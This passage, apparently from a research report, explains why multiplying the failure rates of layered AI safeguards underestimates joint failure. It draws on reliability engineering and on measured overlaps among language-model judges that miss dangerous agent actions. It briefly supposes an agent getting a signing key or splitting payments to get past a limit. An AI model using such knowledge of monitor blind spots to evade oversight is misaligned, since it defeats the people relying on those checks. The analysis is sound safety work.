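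The shape of the distribution is therefore a substantive judgement, and there may be too little data on joint failures to settle it. Troffaes and colleagues consider an example with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, none of which involved all four. The expected share of failures involving all four is 0.1% under one reasonable starting belief and 2.5% under another. They call the variation "somewhat alarming".

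### Rates that could be off by a factor of ten

Engineers often express doubt about a small failure rate as a factor, for example by saying that it could be ten times higher than their best guess. The *lognormal distribution* suits this way of talking. It applies when the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average rate is then exp(μ + s²/2). Raising the rate to the power n multiplies its logarithm by n, so the average of Xⁿ is exp(nμ + n²s²/2). Dividing this by the nth power of the average rate gives the factor by which the product estimate is too low:

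exp(n(n − 1)s²/2).

If the 95th percentile of the rate is ten times its median, s is about 1.4, and the product estimate is about 7 times too low for two layers and 360 times too low for three. If the 95th percentile is only three times the median, the factors are 1.6 and 3.8.

The formula is convenient because it does not depend on the median, but it breaks down because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, while a failure rate can't exceed 1. If the median rate is 1% and the 95th percentile is 10%, the distribution puts a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 on rates above 1. Yet for three layers, these impossible rates supply about four fifths of the average of X³. Treating every rate above 1 as exactly 1 reduces the underestimate from about 360-fold to about 90-fold.

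The problem is negligible for components that fail once in 100,000 demands. But AI safeguards often miss between 1% and 30% of what they should stop, so a beta distribution or a short list of conditions is safer for them. The 360 should serve only as a warning about how fast the error can grow.

### State-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers met this problem decades ago. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor combines the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and other parts into an estimated frequency of accidents such as core damage. Analysts usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps, so an error in that estimate affects every pump of that kind in the plant. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this shared uncertainty the *state-of-knowledge correlation* in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs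 in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They credit its description to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, "Pitfalls in risk calculations".

The guidance gives an example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve's average failure probability is 1.5 in a thousand, and squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million. But both valves share the same uncertain probability, so the correct figure is the average of its square, which is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times higher. The simpler method also understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50, so the result looks far more certain than it is.

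The remedy is to use a simulation that multiplies the failure rates within each run and then averages the results across runs. In each run, the computer draws one value for the uncertain failure rate and uses it for every component whose rate came from the same data. Drawing a separate value for each component would bring back the error. An assessor of an AI stack can do the same in a spreadsheet by drawing one value for how much worse real traffic is than the test set and applying it to every layer tested on that set.

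Drouin and colleagues warn against confusing state-of-knowledge correlation with common-cause failure. A flood that disables two valves is a common cause. The valves have a state-of-knowledge correlation if they fail for unconnected reasons but both fail more often than anyone expected. A risk assessment needs to account for each effect separately. The same holds for AI layers, which may fail on the same difficult cases in addition to sharing uncertainty about their failure rates.

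Screening can hide the error. To keep a reactor model manageable, analysts often discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If they calculate that frequency by multiplying averages, they may discard combinations that belong above the cutoff, and no later step in the assessment will restore them. A developer takes the same risk by dropping a route to harm from a threat model because "four layers would all have to fail."

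The correlation weakens as analysts collect separate data for each kind of component. For AI layers, this suggests having a different team test each layer on its own set of requests, so that a defect in one set affects only one layer's estimated failure rate. The separation would be partial at best, because no team can test an attack that nobody has invented yet.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

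Some shared facts concern the safety argument rather than the layers. The independence assumption may be false, or someone may have made a mistake in a spreadsheet. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

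P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. The reader's estimate can't fall below one in a million, however small the report's figure is.

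Such arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found and repaired a gap in the argument.

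One objection is that a flaw could equally mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. But if a report gives one in a billion, there is hardly any room below that figure and a lot above it, so if doubt about the argument changes the estimate noticeably, it must raise it. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no evidence could be good enough. They reply that a second, independent argument lowers the floor, because both arguments would have to be wrong. They praise an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments, each of which covers the case where the earlier ones fail.

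The weak point of the method is the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult part to estimate. For a stack of safeguards it is easier to handle. If the flaw is only that the layers aren't independent, and the individual failure rates are right, joint failure can't exceed the failure rate of the best layer. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, use this limit for pairs of safety systems. They ask the assessor for the probability d that the two systems fail together more often than independence predicts. The expected joint failure rate is then at most

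(1 − d) × the product of the rates + d × the lower of the two rates.

For two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands, 10% doubt gives a limit of about one in 10,000, a hundred times the product estimate of one in a million. The same reasoning works for more layers. The table assumes that each layer fails 10% of the time and that the assessor has only 1% doubt.

| Layers | Product estimate | Limit with 1% doubt about independence |
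|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.09% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The fourth and later layers change the product estimate but hardly affect the limit, which by then depends on how sure the assessor is that the layers fail independently. For AI safeguards, 1% doubt about independence would usually be far too little. The Claude judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* missed the same actions about five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, so an assessor with no joint data on a similar set of layers should probably expect joint failures to be more common than independence would imply. If the individual rates are also uncertain, as in the slang example, even this limit may be too low.

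Littlewood and Povyakalo developed their method after talking to engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system. The engineers needed a failure rate of one in a million. They multiplied deliberately cautious rates for the two channels, one in 10,000 and one in 100, hoping the caution would cover any modest dependence between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this doesn't show the caution is large enough to offset the optimism of assuming independence.

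Their own approach lets the assessor reduce the doubt by testing the whole system. If the true channel failure rates are no worse than one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, an assessor who starts with 10% doubt about independence needs 43,667 demands without a system failure to support a system failure rate of one in a million. An assessor who starts with 1% doubt needs 1,055, so having good reasons to expect independence at the start can remove the need for tens of thousands of tests.

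### When multiplication can be justified

In one arrangement, an assessor can multiply two small numbers without assuming that the layers fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes the idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The second is a much simpler hard-wired system, and an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults and so would never fail because of one.

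Let p be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. For the simple channel, B, the method replaces the failure rate with q, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. If p and q are both known, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most p × q.

The proof starts from the fact that a perfect B always acts, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. A cautious assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its engineers built it and doesn't vary between demands. A's failure on a given demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect, so the bound is the probability that A fails times the probability that B is imperfect.

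Two ordinary failure rates could not be multiplied like this, because both channels may be prone to fail on the same demands. The probability that a channel is perfect avoids this problem, because a perfect channel handles every demand correctly, whether hard or easy.

The result holds only if "perfect" means that B never allows the harm in question. A proof that B's code meets its specification is good evidence of this but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification might be wrong. B must also have no recorded failures, since a single failure in testing rules out perfection. Littlewood and Rushby say that the entire channel must then be replaced.

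The theorem also takes p and q as known, but an assessor only has beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. If A fails more often than expected, the assessor may start to doubt that the engineers understood the system's purpose, which casts doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby propose representing all such doubts with one number, C, the probability that some common fault makes the system certain to fail. The expected failure rate is then at most about C + P × Q, where P and Q are the assessor's average values of p and q.

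They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. If P is 1 in 1,000 and Q is 1 in 100, their product is also 1 in 100,000, and adding C makes the total 2 in 100,000. Making B ten times more trustworthy would only reduce the total to 1.1 in 100,000. C is therefore another floor on the total, and the assessor has to set it by judgement.

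Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, are less confident that one number can account for the dependence, and say that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. They also found that testing alone may do little to support the claim that a channel is perfect. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests doesn't raise confidence in that claim, because a channel with a tiny failure rate would probably produce the same record.

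So they relax the requirement to *quasi-perfection*, a failure rate low enough that the channel would probably never fail in service. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands gives it about a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A chat service that expects a million harmful requests would need a rate of about 1 in 100 million for the same chance.

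### Which AI safeguards could qualify

A trained refusal, an input classifier or a language-model monitor can't serve as the possibly perfect channel. Tests of such layers routinely find failures, and a single failure shows that a layer isn't perfect. Engineers also can't prove that a classifier is perfect, because there is no complete specification of a harmful request to check it against.

The better candidates are simple limits outside the model. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and a small program at the bank rejects any transfer above $500 that an employee hasn't signed. The program doesn't read the agent's reasoning or assess its intentions. Engineers could inspect every line of the program and perhaps prove that it blocks every unsigned transfer above $500.

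Suppose that the three AI layers from the shared example also check the agent's payments. Together they form channel A, which has an expected joint failure rate of 5.5%. If the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the bank's program has a flaw, and this uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty about the AI layers, the expected failure rate of the whole system is at most 0.28%. That is a twentieth of the rate for the AI layers alone. Adding a fourth AI layer of the same kind instead would only lower the rate to 4.5%. This result doesn't require the AI layers to fail independently of one another.

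The assessor would still have to add C, which might be the larger number. The agent could obtain an employee's signing key or find another way to move money without going through the program. The limit could also be the wrong one. If the agent can do just as much damage with a hundred transfers of $499, the company can lose its money even if the program works perfectly.

For many of the harms that worry AI developers, no simple limit seems to exist. A rule against helping with a dangerous pathogen requires a judgement about what each answer would let someone do. A developer could block everything about biology instead, but would need another classifier to decide which requests are about biology. Removing an ability, for instance by giving an agent no network connection, comes closer to a layer that might be perfect, but the case for its being perfect would still depend on the evidence that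 the agent has no other connection.

An attacker can also make the multiplication invalid. Someone who finds a flaw in the bank's program will try much harder to get past the AI layers, so the layers' failures are no longer independent of the flaw. The 0.28% limit would then not hold. But as long as a flawless program is enough to prevent the harm, the chance of harm can't exceed the 5% chance that the program is flawed, however many attempts the attacker makes.

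## Cases that are hard for every layer

An assessor who knows every layer's failure rate exactly can still badly underestimate how likely the layers are to fail together if the same cases are hard for several of them. Most filters will catch a plainly worded request for a bomb recipe, but many might miss it if the user spreads it over several messages and calls it a chemistry exercise. *Case difficulty* is the probability that a layer fails on a particular case.

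In a hypothetical two-layer system, each layer misses 1% of the easiest 90% of harmful requests and half of the hardest 10%. Each layer's overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. Multiplying the two layers' rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of 0.35%. If the layers fail independently on any given request, the true joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times that estimate. The hard requests account for more than 99% of the joint failures.

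### Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function

The general result comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these people whose program would fail on it. Now pick two of the programs at random, without letting one choice influence the other. On a fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². If the inputs vary as they do in real use, a program's expected failure rate is the average of θ, and the expected joint failure rate is the average of θ². By the covariance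 identity,

expected joint failure = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance of the difficulty is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the product estimate is too low. In the illustrative stack, the variance is 2.16 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 0.35% and 2.5%. Eckhardt and Lee think it unlikely that all inputs are equally difficult in most applications.

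The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that someone might have picked. A particular pair can fail together less often than this average, or never if the two programs fail on entirely different inputs, even though they came from the same population. Similarly, before any joint test, a developer who buys two filters should expect their failures to overlap about as much as a typical pair's, but a test of the actual pair is better evidence. For a language model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies with it, θ(x) can also describe that one model's chance of failing.

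Even programs with low failure rates can fail together much more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. By their formula, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, which is 145 times the estimate from multiplying their failure rates. They also calculate that a majority vote of five programs would be about a hundred times more reliable than one program, while independence predicts an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times.

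Adding voters to a majority vote also makes an error more likely on any input that more than half of potential voters would get wrong. If AI judges each miss a certain kind of dangerous action 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of five misses it 68% of the time. A stack that fails only when every judge fails would still improve with each judge added.

### Repairs to easy and hard cases

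A repair can lower each layer's failure rate while barely changing joint failure. Suppose the developer of the illustrative stack trains both layers until they catch every easy request. Each layer's failure rate falls from 5.9% to 5.0%, and the product estimate falls to 0.25%. Joint failure stays at about 2.5%, because almost all of it came from the hard requests. If the developer had instead reduced each layer's miss rate on hard requests from 50% to 41%, each layer's failure rate would also have fallen to 5.0%, but joint failure would have fallen to 1.7%.

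*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Similarly, if two teams test their layers on the same requests and fix the failures they find, the remaining failures may be mostly ones that both teams overlooked.

### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that one difficulty function applies to every program. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each development method its own difficulty function, so inputs that are hard for programs written one way may be easy for programs written another way. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two difficulty functions, the expected probability that both programs fail is the average of θ₁θ₂ over inputs. This is below the product estimate if θ₁ and θ₂ have negative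 covariance.

Suppose the second layer in the illustrative stack still misses half the requests in one tenth of the total, but that tenth may not be the one that is hard for the first layer. Each layer's failure rate is still 5.9%.

| Share of the first layer's hard requests that are also hard for the second | Joint failure |
|---|---|
| none | 0.11% |
| one tenth | 0.35% |
| half | 1.3% |
| all | 2.5% |

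If no request is hard for both layers, the joint failure rate is less than a third of the product estimate. The product estimate is exactly right when a tenth of the requests that are hard for the first layer are also hard for the second, the same share as among all requests. Any greater overlap makes the estimate too low.

Littlewood and Miller show that using different methods lowers the chance that several programs fail together. For two methods, this follows from expanding (θ₁ − θ₂)², whose average can't be negative. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of two unmixed pairs, one made with each method. But if one method is much better than the other, two layers made with the better method may still fail together less often than the mixed pair.

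*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an ideal pair of programs, each especially unlikely to fail on inputs where the other is especially likely to fail. It mentions aircraft that carry several instruments for measuring speed or altitude, each based on a different physical principle. An AI developer might similarly pair a filter that reads text with a limit on what an agent's account can do, since disguising text to get past the filter wouldn't let the account do more.

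Antivirus software is closer to a stack of AI filters. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a system by Oberheide and colleagues that sent suspicious files to several antivirus engines at once and detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples. This shows that combining different products can work well, but we would need each engine's miss rate and how often the engines missed the same samples to tell whether they failed independently.

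### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

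Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, while fewer than one would be expected under independence, given the programs' individual failure counts. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

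Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so a system that failed only when both programs did would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone. Another pair, with 1,149 and 9,656 failures, failed together on 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected if they failed independently. An assessor who had tested only the second pair might have concluded that the students' programs fail independently.

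Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

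In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, but they also consider that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones. They caution that their result may not extend to other programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment's students had worked too casually and tested too little, so the experiment had not really tested the method. Their own group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had used a stricter process for six programs and removed 82 faults before acceptance, only two of which were identical to each other.

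Knight and Leveson (1990) answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. They also objected to counting identical faults, because several of their own programs had failed together from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The reliability of a system with several programs depends on whether they fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether such failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a process close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent.

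The reply is convincing on independence, but the experiment also showed that redundancy can be worthwhile when failures are not independent. Majority votes among three of the 27 programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA study, groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

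### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, running 23 models in total, were given the original specification and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent system, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. These 48 programs were then run on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

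That ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but it understates how similar most of the failing programs were. About 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures come from pairs that include one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Among the Rust programs alone, independence would imply joint failures on five inputs, but there were 419. Changing the language or the agent system often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the languages differed and both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

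Most of the failing programs went wrong on two hard but unambiguous conditions in the specification, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle.

Other failures did come from ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't say whether to compare an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can disagree in borderline cases under the rounding rule that every program had to use. Knight and Leveson thought that none of their students' shared faults came from an ambiguous specification, although four students had also gone wrong when comparing angles. Similarly, if an AI developer's policy doesn't say whether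 some request is harmful, layers trained on that policy may all misclassify that request in the same way.

Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures at all. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the drop in the mean overstates how much voting helped most groups, because the one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs will usually outvote it. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs and a maximum of 419. Voting removed many isolated mistakes, but it did not remove the shared mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

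The experiment used a single specification and one program per combination, so another run might give different counts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks, using the 224 programming problems and twelve models described earlier in connection with majority votes. Because a few very hard tests could make programs look dependent, the researchers analysed edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, separately from ordinary tests. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than independence predicts was 65.9% on ordinary tests and 71.8% on edge cases.

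Setting aside the obviously difficult cases isn't enough to remove the dependence between the layers' failures, because it also appears in ordinary tests. Some of those tests may still be harder than others in ways nobody has labelled.

The choice of model mattered more than the language or the prompt. Votes among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Using different prompts instead of one raised the figure only from 42% to 44%. If safeguards behave similarly, two monitors with different instructions but the same underlying model will probably share most of their hard cases. However, most of the models in this study were small or fairly old, and writing code is a different task from detecting harm.

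### Telling hard cases from shared uncertainty

Case difficulty and shared uncertainty both increase expected joint failure, and the algebra is the same, but they require different evidence. Case difficulty varies among the requests a stack actually receives, while shared uncertainty is about which of several possible conditions the stack is in now or will be in later.

Suppose one stack receives the illustrative mix of 90% easy and 10% hard requests. A second stack has identical layers and receives only easy requests today, but the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new jailbreak will make every request hard next month. Both stacks have an expected joint failure rate of 2.5% for next month. The assessor now runs 2,000 representative requests through both layers of each stack.

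In the first stack, about 50 requests will get past both layers, while the product estimate predicts seven. This gap reveals the dependence even if nobody knows what makes the hard requests hard. The second stack will most likely have no joint failures, and the doubt about next month will remain, as it did after the tests without slang.

A joint test reveals case difficulty only if it includes hard cases in realistic proportions. If one request in a thousand defeats every layer, a representative test of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such requests. A larger test would reduce that chance, but as Littlewood and colleagues point out for single programs, test results predict reliability only in an environment that selects inputs the same way the test did.

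Even a million joint tests can miss some shared failures. Knight and Leveson graded the students' programs against a reference program, so they would not have detected a mistake that all the programs, including the reference, had in common. They considered such a mistake possible but very unlikely. Grading errors are harder to dismiss in tests of AI safeguards, because deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes judgement.

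An assessor who has measured joint failure directly shouldn't correct it again for case difficulty, because the measured rate already includes it. The assessor should still correct for the possibility that the test wasn't representative. Suppose a large test of the first stack gives the correct 2.5%, but there is a 10% chance that three tenths of real requests are hard instead of one tenth. Joint failure would then be 7.5%, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 7.5%, or 3.0%.

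## Testing the layers together

The most direct way to estimate joint failure is to run every layer on the same cases and count the cases that get past all of them. The count reflects every kind of dependence present in the test, including kinds nobody has thought of. But joint failures are rare, so a joint test needs many more cases than a test of a single layer.

### Running every layer on every case

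The assessor first collects cases that the stack should stop, in roughly the proportions expected in use. Every layer then gives a verdict on every case, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it. The logs of a deployed stack usually lack the later layers' verdicts, because the stack stops at the first block. The assessor puts the verdicts in a table with a row for each case and a column for each layer, marks every miss, and counts the rows where all the layers missed. Finally, the assessor puts an interval around this count and compares it with the product estimate.

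Testing each layer separately on similar material doesn't give the same information as testing the layers together. Harm gets through a stack only if one prompt defeats every layer, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes failing on the same prompt from being vulnerable on the same harmful behaviours.

Failure rates should be calculated from harmful requests only, because including harmless ones makes independent layers look dependent. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of harmful requests, independently of each other, and half the test requests are harmless. As a share of all requests, each layer misses 10% and both miss the same 2%, which is twice the 1% obtained by multiplying the two 10% rates.

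A language model may also give different verdicts when given the same case twice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares two models using all 25 pairings of their answers. The same design would work for two monitors whose verdicts vary.

Finally, someone should read every joint miss. If a grader has wrongly labelled a harmless request as harmful, every good layer will let it through, and it will look like a joint failure. Two such errors among seven joint misses would inflate the measured joint failure rate by 40%.

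### How many cases it takes

A layer with failure rate p stops n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% once p is above roughly 3/n. After n cases without a miss, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is about 1% for 300 cases.

Suppose two layers each stop all 300 of their test cases, which supports a failure rate below 1% for each. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint failure rate below 0.01%, but only if the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the tests support only a joint rate below 1%. Supporting 0.01% directly takes about 30,000 cases with no joint miss, so the assumption replaces about 29,700 tests. The number needed rises to about 47,000 cases if there is one joint miss and about 63,000 if there are two.

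The assessor doesn't have to run the expensive layers on all of these cases. If a cheap filter misses 300 of 30,000 harmful requests, only those 300 can become joint misses, so a human reviewer needs to judge only them. If the reviewer catches all 300, the test supports the 0.01% limit without assuming that the layers fail independently. But the test doesn't measure the reviewer's overall failure rate, so the assessor can't calculate the product estimate or tell how dependent the two layers are. The assessor should also mix harmless requests in with the 300, because a reviewer who knows that every request is harmful will probably catch more than usual.

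When a test produces joint misses, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives the range of rates consistent with the count. Seven joint misses in 560 cases is a rate of 1.25%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 2.6%. Narrowing the interval to within about 20% of the estimate would take 100 joint misses, or 8,000 cases at the same rate.

### Three measures of dependence

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, by Chenglin Yang, contains enough data to work through the main measures. Yang tested one rule layer and four language-model judges on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents. In the formulas below, P is the observed joint failure rate, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of two layers.

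The *coupling ratio* is the joint failure rate divided by the product estimate:

c = P / (p₁p₂).

The coupling ratio is 1 if the layers fail independently. The Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, they would both miss 1.1%, or about 6 actions. They both missed the same 29, or 5.2%, so the coupling ratio is 4.7. An assessor shouldn't apply this ratio to layers with other failure rates, because a coupling ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger failure rate. For two layers that each miss half of all cases, it is at most 2, even if they always fail together.

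The *correlation of misses*, written φ, is the covariance of the two layers' misses, rescaled:

φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

It is 0 under independence and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same cases. For Haiku and Opus it is 0.43. But layers with unequal failure rates can't miss exactly the same cases, so φ then has a ceiling below 1. If p₁ is the lower rate, the ceiling is

φmax = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

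The GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 actions and the Claude Sonnet judge missed 95, including 5 that GPT-5.5 also missed. Their φ was 0.15, and with these totals it could not have exceeded 0.27, even if Sonnet had missed all 8 of the actions GPT-5.5 missed. Yang had considered treating layers as nearly independent if φ was reliably below 0.30, but rejected that test because this pair of judges passed it.

The third measure expresses the joint failure rate as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, N. If N independent layers all failed at the same rate g, they would fail together with probability g to the power N. Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the real layers' failure rates. Setting this probability equal to P and solving for N gives

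N = ln P / ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and P is 0.0518, so N is 2.96 / 2.25, or 1.32. The second judge is worth about a third of an independent layer. Since P can't exceed the failure rate of the best layer, N has a floor:

N ≥ ln(lowest failure rate) / ln g.

N can be as low as 1 only if all the layers have the same failure rate. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, its minimum is 1.41, so their N of 1.57 is much closer to complete overlap than to independence.

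| Pair | Misses by each | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses observed | c | φ (ceiling) | N (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75, 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 0.9 | −0.02 (0.87) | 2.06 (1.06) |
| Haiku and Opus | 59, 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 4.7 | 0.43 (1) | 1.32 (1.00) |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 8, 95 | 1.4 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.15 (0.27) | 1.57 (1.41) |

An assessor cannot tell from any of these measures how safe a pair is. For example, two independent layers that each miss half of all cases have an N of 2 and let through 25% of cases, while two layers that miss the same 1% have an N of 1 and let through only 1%.

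### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang's full test covered 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. Of these, 560 were dangerous, 379 were harmless, and 180 called only for a warning. Yang left the warning group out of both error counts. The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The judges saw each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger.

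As the table shows, the rules and Opus failed together about as often as independence predicts, while Haiku and Opus failed together nearly five times as often. These counts treat an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human. If referrals count as misses, any two judges are equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges are equivalent to only 1.65. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the dangerous actions. Paired with each of the other judges, it gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, so adding another vendor brought little independence.

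All five original layers missed the action in 2 of 560 cases, or 0.36%. That is about 90 times the estimate of about 1 in 26,000 obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates, with referrals counted as misses. With only two joint misses, the interval is wide, from 0.04% to 1.3%, but even its lower end is 11 times the product estimate. Testing only the rules and Opus together would have given no warning of this.

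The result for the rules is also less certain than the table suggests. Yang formally tested whether the rules and each judge were close to independent, and none of the four pairs passed. Three of the pairs had so little data that even a perfectly independent result would not have passed. Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team. Every layer missed most of the scripts, and the pairs that combined the rules with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The pairs of judges were closer to complete overlap.

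The cloud rules that lowered the rule layer's miss rate without reducing joint failures also show a weakness in N. On the collection where these rules had the most effect, N for the rule layer and Opus fell from 2.05 to 1.88 (with referrals counted as misses), because the rule layer missed fewer actions on its own while the joint misses stayed the same. The lower N made the layers look more dependent, even though the rules had done no harm.

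An assessor deciding whether to add a layer can instead count how many of the stack's current failures the new layer would catch. Yang did this for each of the four possible groups of three judges, counting referrals as misses. Across the four groups, adding the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the three judges had missed, while adding the remaining judge caught 22.

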